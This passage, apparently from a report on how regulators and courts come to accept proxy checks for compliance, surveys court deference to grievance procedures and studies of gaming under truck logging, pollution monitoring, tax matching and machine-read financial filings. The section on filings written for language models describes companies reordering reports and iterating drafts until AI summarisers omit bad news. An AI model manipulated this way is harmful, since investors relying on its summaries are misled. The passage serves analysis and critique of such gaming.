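The 2011 study was about when judges defer. Krieger and colleagues used the same opinions to study whether results differed when judges deferred. On average, judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion, examined 0.22 and found them adequate, and examined 0.20 and found them inadequate. They therefore deferred to about half of the structures they used in their reasoning.

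They then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the others are held constant. The outcome was whether the employee won at least something, which happened in 43% of the opinions. The controls included the plaintiff's race, sex and type of job, support from a government agency or public interest group, the legal theory, the stage of the case, who had won in the lower court, and the year.

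Each structure to which a judge deferred had a coefficient of −1.10. The employee's odds are therefore multiplied by

e^(−1.10) ≈ 0.33

Employers did almost as well when the judge accepted a structure without examining it as when the judge examined it and found it adequate. An employee who would otherwise have had an even chance of winning had a 25% chance after one unexamined structure and a 10% chance after two. One structure that the judge examined and found adequate reduced the same employee's chance to 23% (a coefficient of −1.19).

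The coefficient for a structure that the judge found inadequate is 4.23, which multiplies the employee's odds of winning by almost 70. No event outside the opinion has an effect that large. The coefficient is so large because a judge who writes that a company's procedure was a sham has usually more or less decided the case. The measure of deference also comes from the text of the opinion, so its coefficient needs the same caution.

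Judges' politics made a difference in an unexpected way. Krieger and colleagues scored each judge from liberal to conservative using the voting records of the president and senators behind the appointment. Without deference, employees did better before liberal judges. But deference was associated with a larger drop in their chances when the judge was liberal. The published coefficients imply the following for a case in which an employee would have an even chance before a judge in the political middle who doesn't defer:

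| Structures to which the judge defers | Employee's chance, liberal judge | Employee's chance, conservative judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 42% |
| One | 21% | 27% |
| Two | 5% | 15% |

Once a judge defers to even one company structure, employees no longer fare better before a liberal judge than before a conservative one. The small reversal in the lower rows could easily be noise, since the difference between liberal and conservative judges is much less certain than the overall effect of deference. Krieger and colleagues suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by the trappings of due process. This is plausible because a grievance procedure with hearings and appeals resembles a court, but their data contain no test of it.

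### Which structures worked

How much harm judges did by trusting company procedures without examining them depends on whether the procedures prevented discrimination. The main evidence Krieger and colleagues cite is a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, who measured whether women and minorities became better represented in management after companies adopted various programs.

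The number of women and minority managers grew where a company had tangible goals and somebody held it to them. One example is an agreement with the federal office that oversees government contractors, with targets and dates for hiring or promotion. Many of the most common programs, including diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs for minority employees, had little effect, and some may have hurt the groups they were meant to help.

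The pattern fits the ten-hour example, in which a second check helped only if it measured the neglected duty itself. A promotion target measures the result the law is meant to produce, while training attendance is a proxy that a company can maximize without promoting anyone. But a judge in a discrimination suit has to decide how the company treated the plaintiff, not whether it has enough women in management. A company with a good overall record can still have fired a plaintiff because of her race, and a grievance procedure might prevent unfair dismissals without changing the makeup of management. The 2006 findings therefore give good reason to doubt that the structures deserved automatic trust, but they don't show that judges decided any particular share of cases wrongly.

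The spread of these structures is another reason for doubt. A procedure is evidence of fairness only if fair employers are more likely to have one than unfair employers. Suppose that in 1970, 30% of fair employers and 10% of unfair ones had a grievance procedure. Learning that a company had one would then triple the odds that it was fair. If the shares had risen to 95% and 90% by 1995, the same fact would raise the odds by only about 6%. These figures are invented, but the real structures did become standard over this period, so their value as evidence probably fell as judges gave them more weight.

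Judges might still have good reasons to reward procedures. Legal scholars including Susan Sturm and Orly Lobel favor what they call *new governance*, in which courts and agencies encourage employers to design their own training programs, codes and complaint channels, rather than only punish discrimination after it happens. If courts gave no credit for good procedures, employers would have less reason to pay for them. The argument assumes that judges can tell a good procedure from a cosmetic one, and Krieger and colleagues think their results count against that assumption. They advise enforcement agencies not to recommend formal policies without also using tangible measures of whether the policies work.

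### Did deference decide the cases?

A judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention the grievance procedure to make the opinion more convincing. Deference to the procedure would then be a result of the employer's victory, not its cause. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't settle this, because they don't record how a judge reached a decision, but they offer two kinds of evidence against this explanation.

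The coefficient on deference doesn't shrink when the regression controls for judges' politics, as it should if conservative judges were using procedures as an excuse to rule against employees. It also persists in comparisons among opinions by the same judge, so neither a judge's politics nor any other fixed trait explains the pattern.

The other evidence comes from rulings on *summary judgment*, which an employer can request to end a case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the employee. In these rulings, a judge must not draw inferences in the employer's favor. But a judge who treats a grievance procedure as a sign that a company didn't intend to discriminate is drawing such an inference. Krieger and colleagues argue that no judge would do this knowingly, especially in a district court, where an appeal could expose the mistake. If deference were a deliberate cover for decisions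 already made, it should be rare in these opinions or unrelated to who won. In the 450 summary judgment opinions, the coefficient was −1.18, about the same as in the full sample.

They conclude that judges often don't notice they are drawing an inference, because a formal procedure brings fairness and good management to mind. They point to experiments by Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues (2013), in which white people and men read about hypothetical companies. Participants were more likely to think a company treated women and minorities fairly if its description included diversity programs, even when other facts showed that it had disadvantaged those groups. The experiments make the mechanism plausible, although the participants, unlike judges, didn't have a case file or arguments from lawyers on both sides.

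To an outsider, the summary judgment test seems less decisive than Krieger and colleagues suggest. A judge who is convinced that an employee has no case still has to write several pages explaining why, and the company's procedures are convenient material. Citing them isn't cynical, and the rule against inferences wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

Neither kind of evidence deals with the strength of the employee's case, which is probably the most serious problem. Judges may examine a company's procedures less closely when the employee has little evidence. In a hypothetical set of 200 cases, employees win 20% of the 100 weak ones and 60% of the 100 strong ones. Judges defer in 50 of the weak cases and 10 of the strong ones, and deference has no effect on the result. Employees still win only 27% of the cases with deference, compared with 46% of the others, so their odds of winning are less than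 half as high. Controls such as who won in the lower court capture some of the difference in strength, but an opinion written by the judge who rejected a claim is a poor guide to how strong the claim was.

The coding has a related weakness. American judges mostly decide the points that the parties raise, so if an employee's lawyer never argued that the complaint procedure was defective, a judge who didn't examine it was arguably just doing the job. In such cases, part of what the coders recorded as deference by the judge began as an omission by the lawyer. Krieger and colleagues advise plaintiffs' lawyers to gather evidence on whether procedures work and put it before the judge, so they evidently think lawyers often don't.

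Krieger and colleagues regard their count of deference as a minimum, because the coders classified an opinion as scrutiny if the judge looked even briefly at a procedure's quality. A judge can also think about quality without writing it down, in which case the count would overstate deference. The judgment calls about lip service don't seem to matter much, since two coders had to agree on each one and the results barely changed when the researchers left those cases out.

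The choice of cases is harder to assess. Most discrimination complaints end without a judicial opinion, often in a settlement. If a company's procedure discourages employees from suing at all, that effect doesn't appear in the opinions, so Krieger and colleagues expect their estimates to be too low. The rise over time might also be partly an artifact of greater use of summary judgment. Three Supreme Court decisions in 1986 encouraged it, and a judge who grants it to an employer has to explain in writing why the employee's evidence isn't enough. More opinions of that type would probably mean more opinions that cite company procedures, even if judges' attitudes hadn't changed.

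These doubts matter a lot for the claim that employees lost cases they should have won, and the estimated 67% cut in the odds is probably too large as a causal effect. They matter less for the claim that courts came to accept procedures as signs of compliance. A company lawyer who read *Leopold* in 2001 would learn that a defective harassment policy can be good enough, and it would make no difference to her whether the policy persuaded the judge or was merely cited in the opinion. Krieger and colleagues make this point convincingly.

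### Banks and other regulated firms

Edelman's theory requires a vague legal duty, an outcome that outsiders can't easily see, and intermediaries who tell firms what compliance looks like. None of these is specific to discrimination, and financial regulation seems to meet all three. Edelman published a version of the theory in a 2007 book on private equity and capital market regulation.

American banks, for example, must have an anti-money-laundering program that meets the standard of being "reasonably designed" to comply with the law. Nobody knows how much criminal money passes through a bank unnoticed, so neither the bank nor its regulator can easily tell whether the program works. In place of that evidence, consultants, auditors and software vendors offer advice on what a reasonable program contains. Bamberger describes a similar situation with risk management software before the financial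 crisis, when regulators had told banks to manage risk and left much of the method to them.

Some differences between bank examiners and judges should make deference weaker in banking. A federal judge sees one dispute, once, through the evidence the two sides present, whereas a bank examiner comes back, can demand internal records, and doesn't have to wait for an injured customer to hire a lawyer.

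The structures also differ in legal status. Discrimination law never required a grievance procedure, so a judge who treated one as proof of compliance was adding something to the law. Money laundering law does require banks to appoint a compliance officer, train their staff and arrange independent tests of the program, so an examiner who checks for these is applying the law as written. She accepts too much only if she never checks whether the program catches anything. Measuring how often that happens would require a count like Edelman's, using examination reports instead of court opinions, and American bank regulators keep those reports confidential.

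### From grievance procedures to green dashboards

The employment cases are the best evidence that an authority can adopt a proxy without deciding to. Judges accepted grievance procedures as proof of fair treatment though no statute required it, and they did so years before the Supreme Court gave procedures a role in harassment law. The same could happen if a customer sued the lender over a data leak. The lender's lawyer would show that a manager had reviewed all 2,000 accounts within 90 days. If the judge then wrote that the lender had taken appropriate care, without asking what a review involved, Edelman's coders would have classified the opinion as deference.

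She also found that judges deferred most when they had to rule on something unobservable, such as intent. Whether access was "appropriate" or a security program "reasonable" is similarly unobservable, so courts will probably be more tempted to rely on a machine's pass in those cases than in a dispute over a filing date. As with grievance procedures, a pass will be weaker evidence about a firm once every competitor has bought the same software and passes too.

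Judges might find a machine's result more persuasive than a company handbook. A handbook only promises that the company will do something, but a report that software tested 2,000 accounts looks as if somebody has already done the scrutiny that Krieger and colleagues want from judges. The lender's query, however, checked only for a date. This is a guess, because the opinions end in 1999 and contain nothing comparable. They also can't show whether the change would take decades again. It could be faster, because a vendor can update every customer's software overnight, while grievance procedures spread gradually through professional networks.

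The analogy fails for duties that a machine can test directly, such as a requirement to encrypt customer files. A grievance procedure was only indirect evidence about a manager's motives, but software can check whether the files are encrypted, which is what the duty requires.

AI agents could also make it cheaper to scrutinize how a company's procedures work in practice. Krieger and colleagues ask employees' lawyers to find out how a procedure operated in other cases and whether it ever achieved anything, but most dismissed employees can't afford this. An agent with access to the company's files could read every complaint from the past ten years and check how many complainants still worked there a year later. In a case like *McDowell*, it could quickly find the men whose wives worked for the company. Such evidence would help employees whose judges would otherwise never hear about a procedure's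 defects. The judge in *Leopold* already knew that the plaintiff had to report the harassment to the man she accused of it, so an agent wouldn't have helped her.

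## What companies and drivers changed once machines were checking

Court opinions show which procedures judges accepted, but not how employers behaved once they knew a procedure would protect them. Evidence about behavior is better where a machine took over some of the checking and researchers could measure something the machine missed. Four statistical studies of such cases cover truck drivers and air pollution in the United States, company taxes in Ecuador, and the wording of American companies' financial reports.

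The four checks used a logging device, an air filter, a comparison of tax databases and a count of negative words. None involved an AI agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts substitution in each case because the check covered only part of what mattered, and all four studies test for it.

### Truck drivers on the clock

American rules limit the hours that truck drivers may work, because tired drivers are more dangerous. For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks. These were easy to falsify, and many drivers had a reason to falsify them because they were paid by the mile. On December 18, 2017, the Department of Transportation began to require an electronic logging device in nearly every semi-truck. In 2015 it had predicted that the requirement would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

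Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, asked whether drivers who could no longer drive longer than the rules allowed broke other rules instead. According to a summary by Walton College, the business school at the University of Arkansas, they used 4 million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to the start of September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study used eight of these companies as a comparison group for smaller ones, which had probably waited for the law to require the devices.

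After the mandate, companies with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Scott and colleagues use the criminology term *offense displacement* for a shift from a monitored offense to an unmonitored one.

The drivers' pay explains why they might speed. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles by driving for 12 hours at 60 mph, but logged only 11 hours, the legal maximum. Once a device limits him to 11 hours, he has to average more than 65 mph to earn the same. Drivers also have less leeway because the devices track them to the second, instead of in 15-minute steps as paper logs did. Land Line, a magazine for truckers, describes the pressure to find a safe parking place before their hours run out.

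Crashes among small carriers did not fall, and they may have risen. Heavy Duty Trucking quotes Balthrop as saying that accidents among small carriers and independent owner-operators increased relative to those at large companies. A 2019 version of the research also found more crashes among owner-operators. Drivers may have replaced one offense with a deadlier one, since other research links fatal crashes more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

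The percentages understate the problem because hours violations were less common than speeding violations. *Electronic Logging Devices* (2023), from FMCSA, the federal agency for trucking safety, reports that 1.19% of driver inspections led to an hours violation in December 2017, compared with 0.68% since April 2018. The rate for speeding violations was 4.45% of drivers in 2018, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*. At those national rates, a 43% fall in hours violations would mean about 0.5 fewer per hundred drivers, while a 26% rise in speeding violations would mean about 1.2 more. These estimates are rough because the rates cover carriers of all sizes.

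The main weakness of the research is its comparison group, because a company with thousands of trucks is a poor stand-in for a driver who owns one. If demand for freight surged in 2018, for instance, owner-operators might have hurried more than salaried fleet drivers even without logging devices. Officers can also record only the unsafe driving they see, so some of the increase could reflect a change in what they were looking for. The crash results are less certain than the violation results, because crashes are much rarer and strict enforcement began only on April 1, 2018, five months before the data end.

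Later figures don't show how the mandate affected safety. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% through 2023, but the mandate was already in force at the start of that period, so something else may have caused the rise. Fatal crashes involving large trucks increased by 13% between 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic was changing all traffic. FreightWaves reports that the Department of Transportation says "confounding factors" make it hard to isolate the mandate's effect on safety.

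The trucking agency declined to tell FreightWaves whether the rule had made roads safer. Yet in its 2023 report, it said the devices "are working" and cited the drop in hours violations as evidence. That drop means drivers are passing the check more often, but it can't show whether the mandate prevented crashes, which was its purpose.

Unlike the lender's software, the logging device checks the rule as written. The rule limits hours, and the device counts them more accurately than a logbook. But the rule's purpose is safe driving, and hours at work are only a proxy for that. This mattered less when logbooks were inaccurate, because a driver who could hide an extra hour had less need to speed. Scott and colleagues advise trucking companies to watch for drivers who collect unsafe-driving violations, which adds the second check from the ten-hour example.

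### Cleaner air every sixth day

Under the Clean Air Act, American counties have to keep fine particles in outdoor air below national limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings from monitoring sites to decide which counties comply. Factories in a county that fails face stricter permits and more frequent inspections. If the county keeps failing, the EPA can block almost any federal highway project there.

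Most particle monitors draw air through a filter, which staff collect and analyze in a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites take samples only one day in six. It publishes the dates before the year begins, so anyone who wants a clean reading can look up which days will be sampled.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite instrument to estimate particle pollution on the other five days from how particles in the air scatter and absorb sunlight. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013 at 1,193 sites in 563 counties. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the average difference between weekdays and weekends.

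The six-day cycle makes this an unusually clean comparison because weather doesn't follow one and, over time, the monitored day falls equally often on every day of the week. Zou also checked places where nobody would gain from creating a gap. He found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit.

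The strongest evidence comes from 490 monitoring sites that later closed. While they operated, the air around them was about 2.1% dirtier on unmonitored days. After they closed, that gap disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days when the monitors would have run. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days without adding it back on the others. Monitoring improved the air a little, but only on the one day in six when the monitors ran.

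The gap widened to more than 7% when a county's fine-particle readings in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic meter, the annual limit at the time. Zou found no gap when recent readings had been far below the limit.

A gap of that size could change whether a county meets the standard. If the air were 7% dirtier on unmonitored days all year, a county with a true average of 15.5 would record about 14.6 and pass. This example exaggerates the likely effect, because the large gaps appeared only after bad months and the EPA averaged readings over three years. The satellite also measures the whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning, while a filter collects particles at ground level for 24 hours, so the percentage gap in satellite readings needn't match the gap at ground level.

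It is much less clear who was responsible. Zou suspects that local governments played a part, because they see the readings, forecast the air quality and share the penalties. Many issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. In records from 346 areas, these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one.

That pattern is hard to explain innocently, but it accounts for little of the 1.6% pollution gap. Warnings are rare, so 10% more of them means about one extra warning per thousand monitored days. Even if each extra warning eliminated all pollution that day, average pollution on monitored days would fall by only about 0.1%.

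Factories are the obvious possible cause of the gaps. Large gaps were more common in counties where many people worked in mining or in making wood products. Wood plants run at about 60% of their capacity, so they could easily move some work to another day, whereas coal power plants often run around the clock. This is a correlation across counties, and Zou has no records of a plant changing its schedule.

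More frequent checks seem to help. At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou saw signs of gaming at some sites far from any daily monitor. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost roughly $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring, so running about 600 sites on the six-day schedule saved around $12 million a year. Rerunning software costs much less than replacing a filter, so this form of substitution should be rarer when an AI agent examines records every night. It could return where checks happen on known dates, as with a yearly audit.

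Constant monitoring doesn't help if the people under scrutiny control the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors went offline when local governments expected bad air. They began with a monitor in Jersey City that officials allegedly shut down on purpose during a traffic jam in 2013, and found that it took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Deliberate shutdowns are closer to fraud than to compliance drift. Taking control of the recording away from local officials can make a large difference. In China, automatic monitors raised reported levels of coarse particles by 35%, a result that Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney re-examined in *Replication*.

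### Higher revenue and higher costs in Ecuador

A company can reduce its tax bill by hiding sales or inventing expenses. In 2011 Ecuador's tax authority began its first large-scale effort to catch hidden sales. It already had digital records of what companies bought from each supplier, which it could add up to estimate the supplier's sales. Credit card, customs and bank records showed some of the sales those records missed. When the total exceeded the revenue on a company's tax return, the authority could email the company to ask for a corrected return.

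In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied almost 8,000 of these notices, which covered tax returns for 2008 to 2010. Those years were already over, so a company could change only what it reported.

Most companies did nothing, and only 11% to 19% filed a corrected return, depending on the year. About 7% of the emails in the later rounds bounced, and others probably went to people who had left the company, but the main reason seems to be that the notices were not legally enforceable. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if somebody had delivered it by hand, which cost too much.

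The companies that did respond seem to have corrected only as much as they thought the authority could see. Notices for 2009 and 2010 included the authority's own estimate of the company's revenue, and more than a third of the companies that filed a correction matched it exactly. Companies that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between their original figure and the estimate. Notices for 2008 mentioned a discrepancy without giving the amount, and the increase was only 36 cents per dollar. The comparison is imperfect because the authority chose the 2008 companies somewhat differently.

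For each dollar of added revenue, companies also added 96 cents of costs. The authority's sample notice compares reported revenue of $190,500 with an estimate of $255,300, a gap of $64,800. A company with that gap that followed the average pattern would add about $60,300 in revenue and $57,900 in costs, leaving $2,400 of extra profit. Companies had to give 15% of profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so it would owe about $500 more in tax. If it had added the full $64,800 and left its costs unchanged, it would have owed almost $13,800 more.

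The notices raised about $2 million in total. They would have raised around $23 million if the companies that filed corrections had corrected only their revenue.

Costs were the easier figure to adjust because the authority's data set a minimum for them but no maximum. If suppliers report $80,000 of sales to a company, the company must have spent at least that much. But it may also have spent money that nobody reported, so a claim of $120,000 could be honest, and it would take an audit to find out. Companies most often changed "Other Administrative Costs", which is among the hardest items on a tax return to verify.

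Carrillo and colleagues had no formal control group. They compared each company's return before and after the notice, assuming the company wouldn't have filed a correction without one. That assumption seems safe, because hardly any company corrected an old return in the weeks before the notices, and companies that received no notice still didn't afterward.

It is harder to tell whether the extra costs were false. Some companies may have hidden real expenses along with real sales to look small. Carrillo and colleagues found that 26% of all returns reported lower costs than the company's suppliers and import records implied. The companies that received notices had previously reported costs of about 93 cents per dollar of revenue, so 96 cents per dollar of added revenue isn't absurd. The added revenue may have come from a hidden part of the business that really did earn very little.

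Carrillo and colleagues reply that if the added costs were real, companies with healthy profit margins on their original returns should also have had healthy margins on the added business, but the correlation between the two was −0.01. Among companies that raised their revenue, 38% had originally reported none, which is hard to explain as forgetfulness. They conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake. Their evidence supports this, though it can't show what share of the 96 cents was invented.

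The tax authority's staff said they were following up on the corrected returns, but this required the slow, expensive audits that the database comparison was supposed to avoid. An AI agent that could read invoices and contracts might make those audits cheaper. Companies might then send it more invoices for administrative services, since a company that invents a cost can produce a document to support it.

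### Financial reports with fewer negative words

Publicly traded American companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors once read these reports themselves, but many now use software to download them in bulk and score their tone. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid saying words that such software might pick up, because they could affect his company's share price.

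In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020; published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues investigated whether companies do the same in writing. They estimated each company's machine readership from the SEC's download records, counting any internet address that downloaded more than 50 companies' filings in a day as a machine. By this measure, machines' share of downloads rose from 39% in 2003 to 78% in 2016. Half of the ten biggest downloaders were hedge funds known for automated trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

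Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process, for instance by clearly separating tables and using standard characters. This is harmless, and probably useful. Changes in tone are more troubling because they can alter a reader's view of the company when the business hasn't changed. Tone is also harder to study, since a successful company will naturally use fewer gloomy words.

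To separate the two, Cao and colleagues used a change in how software measured tone. Researchers had long counted negative words with a general-purpose list from Harvard, which works badly for finance. For example, it counts "liability" as negative, although in an annual report the word is usually an accounting term. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents, which became a standard tool for scoring them. If companies were writing for software, those with many machine readers should have begun to avoid the words on the new list after 2011, but not those on the old one.

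This happened in a dataset of more than 320,000 filings. On average, 1.63 of every hundred words in a filing were on the new list. After 2011, companies with machine readership one standard deviation higher cut that figure by about 0.1 more than other companies did. In a 10,000-word report, that is about ten fewer negative words out of 163. They didn't cut words on the Harvard list, and may have used slightly more of them, perhaps as synonyms. Before 2011, companies with many or few machine readers had followed similar trends.

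The words that became rarer include "restatement", "misstatement", "declined", "alleged" and "late". Some of these describe events that investors would want to know about. A company that writes "we revised our earlier figures" has still disclosed a restatement. A human reader will notice it, but a program that counts words from a list won't detect it.

Companies also seem to have weighed the risks. Those about to raise money from outside investors avoided the listed words more than others did, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided them less. Both patterns fit companies choosing their tone deliberately better than they fit a change in fashion.

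Loughran and McDonald's paper had been available online since 2009, so the timing is less sharp than its publication date suggests. The economy was also recovering from the financial crisis in the years after 2011. Companies with many machine readers tended to be large and heavily traded, and they may have had fewer restatements and closures to report. Cao and colleagues still found the effect after accounting for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, but there are many other kinds of bad news.

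Cao and colleagues repeated the test with BERT, a more capable language model that Google released in 2018. BERT takes account of word order and context, so it can recognize a negative sentence that contains no listed word. The SEC had stopped publishing download records in 2017, so they estimated machine readership in other ways. One measure was the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that advertised AI jobs. Another was the supply of people with computing degrees in the states where its investors had their headquarters, which the company could hardly influence. On both measures, companies with more AI-equipped investors reduced their share of negative sentences more than other companies did after 2018.

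This second result is weaker than the first. The data end in 2019 and leave out 2018, so "after BERT" means a single year. Cao and colleagues scored the sentences with FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text. FinBERT appeared in 2020, so no company could have tested its 2019 report against it. Companies might have learned to write text that language models in general score well, but a year seems short for that.

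Neither test shows that investors were misled. The new list became worse at predicting share prices after 2011. Companies may have learned to avoid its words, but methods for predicting share prices also often stop working once they are published, because traders start to use them.

### Filings written for language models

Modern language models should be harder to fool with synonyms, since they can recognize phrases like "revised its earlier figures". But they have other weaknesses that companies have begun to exploit. Bloomberg Law's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down information executives would prefer not to highlight.

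One method is to change the order of a report's contents. Bloomberg Government's version of the article describes a teacher named Levy who gives students a company's annual report and lets them move paragraphs and sections but not rewrite them. Some models pay less attention to the middle of a document, so unwelcome news placed there may not reach the summary. Other students then try to undo the bias with better prompts. Every sentence in a reordered report could be true and complete, and a lawyer comparing it with the disclosure rules might find nothing wrong.

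File formats matter too. USTP's *Study*, from an Austrian university, found that annual reports published as web pages appeared in chatbots' answers three times as often as those published as PDFs. ChatGPT relied on outside sources in 24% of cases for companies with PDF reports, compared with 7% for companies with web page reports. This gives companies a reason to publish their reports as web pages, which would probably help human readers as well. Advice on the subject is already for sale, including from DFIN, which sells services for preparing financial filings and published *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026).

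The evidence so far shows that companies can tailor their filings to large language models and that some do. Nobody has yet studied this the way Cao and colleagues studied the 2011 word list, with hundreds of thousands of filings and a comparison group. Such a study would be harder because the word list is public and fixed, while each investor may use a different model with different instructions. That variety would also make it harder for companies to know what to write for. But a company can now ask several popular models to summarize a draft and keep rearranging it until all of them leave out the bad news, at almost no cost.

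### How the four cases compare

The tax notices in Ecuador are the clearest case of substitution, since the improved score and the disappointing outcome appear on the same tax return. The six-day calendar gives Zou the best comparison, but his effect is the smallest and he can't identify who caused most of it. The trucking data include the most important outcome, deaths and injuries on the road, but have the weakest comparison group. Cao and colleagues have a clever design and a very large sample, but they don't directly measure whether investors became less informed.

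The effects also differ greatly in size. Ecuadorian companies offset nearly all of their added revenue, while machine readership changed the number of negative words by only about 5%. One possible reason is that some substitutes take less effort or carry less risk than others. Typing a larger number into a line for administrative costs takes a minute, and the chance of an audit was low. Rewording a report is also easy, but a company that plays down bad news may face a lawsuit from its shareholders. Cutting pollution for a day means slowing a plant or persuading people to drive less. The four cases differ in too many ways to prove this explanation, but it fits the theory, and it's a reason for concern about AI agents, which make documents and explanations very easy to produce.

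None of the researchers studied how an authority comes to accept a measure. In trucking, air quality and tax, an authority had chosen the measure before the research began, so the researchers could observe only how people responded to it. In Ecuador, the tax authority still doubted returns that matched its own figures. Cao and colleagues studied software that belonged to investors, who have no power to declare that a company has obeyed the law.

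The study by Cao and colleagues is still the closest to an AI agent that checks compliance, because it is the only one in which the machine reads language. An agent reviewing the lender's data-access policy would also judge prose that the lender can rewrite. The restraint that the study found may be weaker for an internal policy, since few people outside the company will ever read it, whereas shareholders can sue over a misleading annual report.

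## Field trials and reforms that made checks more truthful

Companies also learn to satisfy human inspectors, so the evidence of drivers, factories and taxpayers working around machines has to be compared with how people respond to human checks. A regulator considering whether to let an AI agent check compliance needs to know how honest the existing checks are. In two large cases, factory audits in India and air quality reports in China, the checks were far from honest. Researchers in both countries also measured what happened when the checks changed, and their results are the best reason to doubt that drift is inevitable.

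### Audits that cost less than the tests

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. On paper the system is strict. Auditors must be recertified every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for inaccurate reports. A plant that submits no audit risks closure.

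But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and most plants in the study made textiles. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but lost.

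To check the auditors' reports, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to take new samples at the same spots, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

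This was symbolic compliance with no software involved. Every plant that submitted an audit had a certified report with readings, but the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the information was unreliable.

### Four changes for the auditors

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year randomized trial at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, four things changed:

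- A random draw assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that one.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers re-checked a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds, but not which readings the engineers would pick.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

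False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 to about 5 of every 100 readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, auditing some plants that had hired them and others assigned to them. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at one that had hired it, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors.

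Plants knew the dates of the audit visits, so some may have cleaned up for the day, much as pollution dipped on the EPA's published monitoring days. An honest auditor would then look dishonest when the engineers arrived unannounced. But plants under the new system also knew their dates, and the gap nearly disappeared there, so advance notice can't explain much of the original gap.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them caused the improvement. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, and only at plants under the new system. That suggests the bonus helped, but it can't have been the auditors' only motive. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been inventing readings would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit to take real ones. The most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees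 more than the least accurate. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit would have done better to keep inventing readings, so fear of losing certification or future assignments probably mattered as well.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

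Biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, averaged 191 milligrams per liter among plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere. The legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per liter, which would leave an average plant at more than four times the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points under the new system, from 57% under the old one.

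The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, and they were also the most likely to be penalized. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading of up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when the reading was above ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

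The pollution result is more fragile than the one on honesty because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated fall in pollution from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were real, since the plants had long records of violations. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

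Inventing readings is fraud, so the trial is mainly evidence about how to reduce fraud. It is also relevant to drift because the auditors' test measured pollution itself. Once the readings were true, a plant that wanted a better score had to emit less, at least on sampling days.

### The same instruments with a new reporting line

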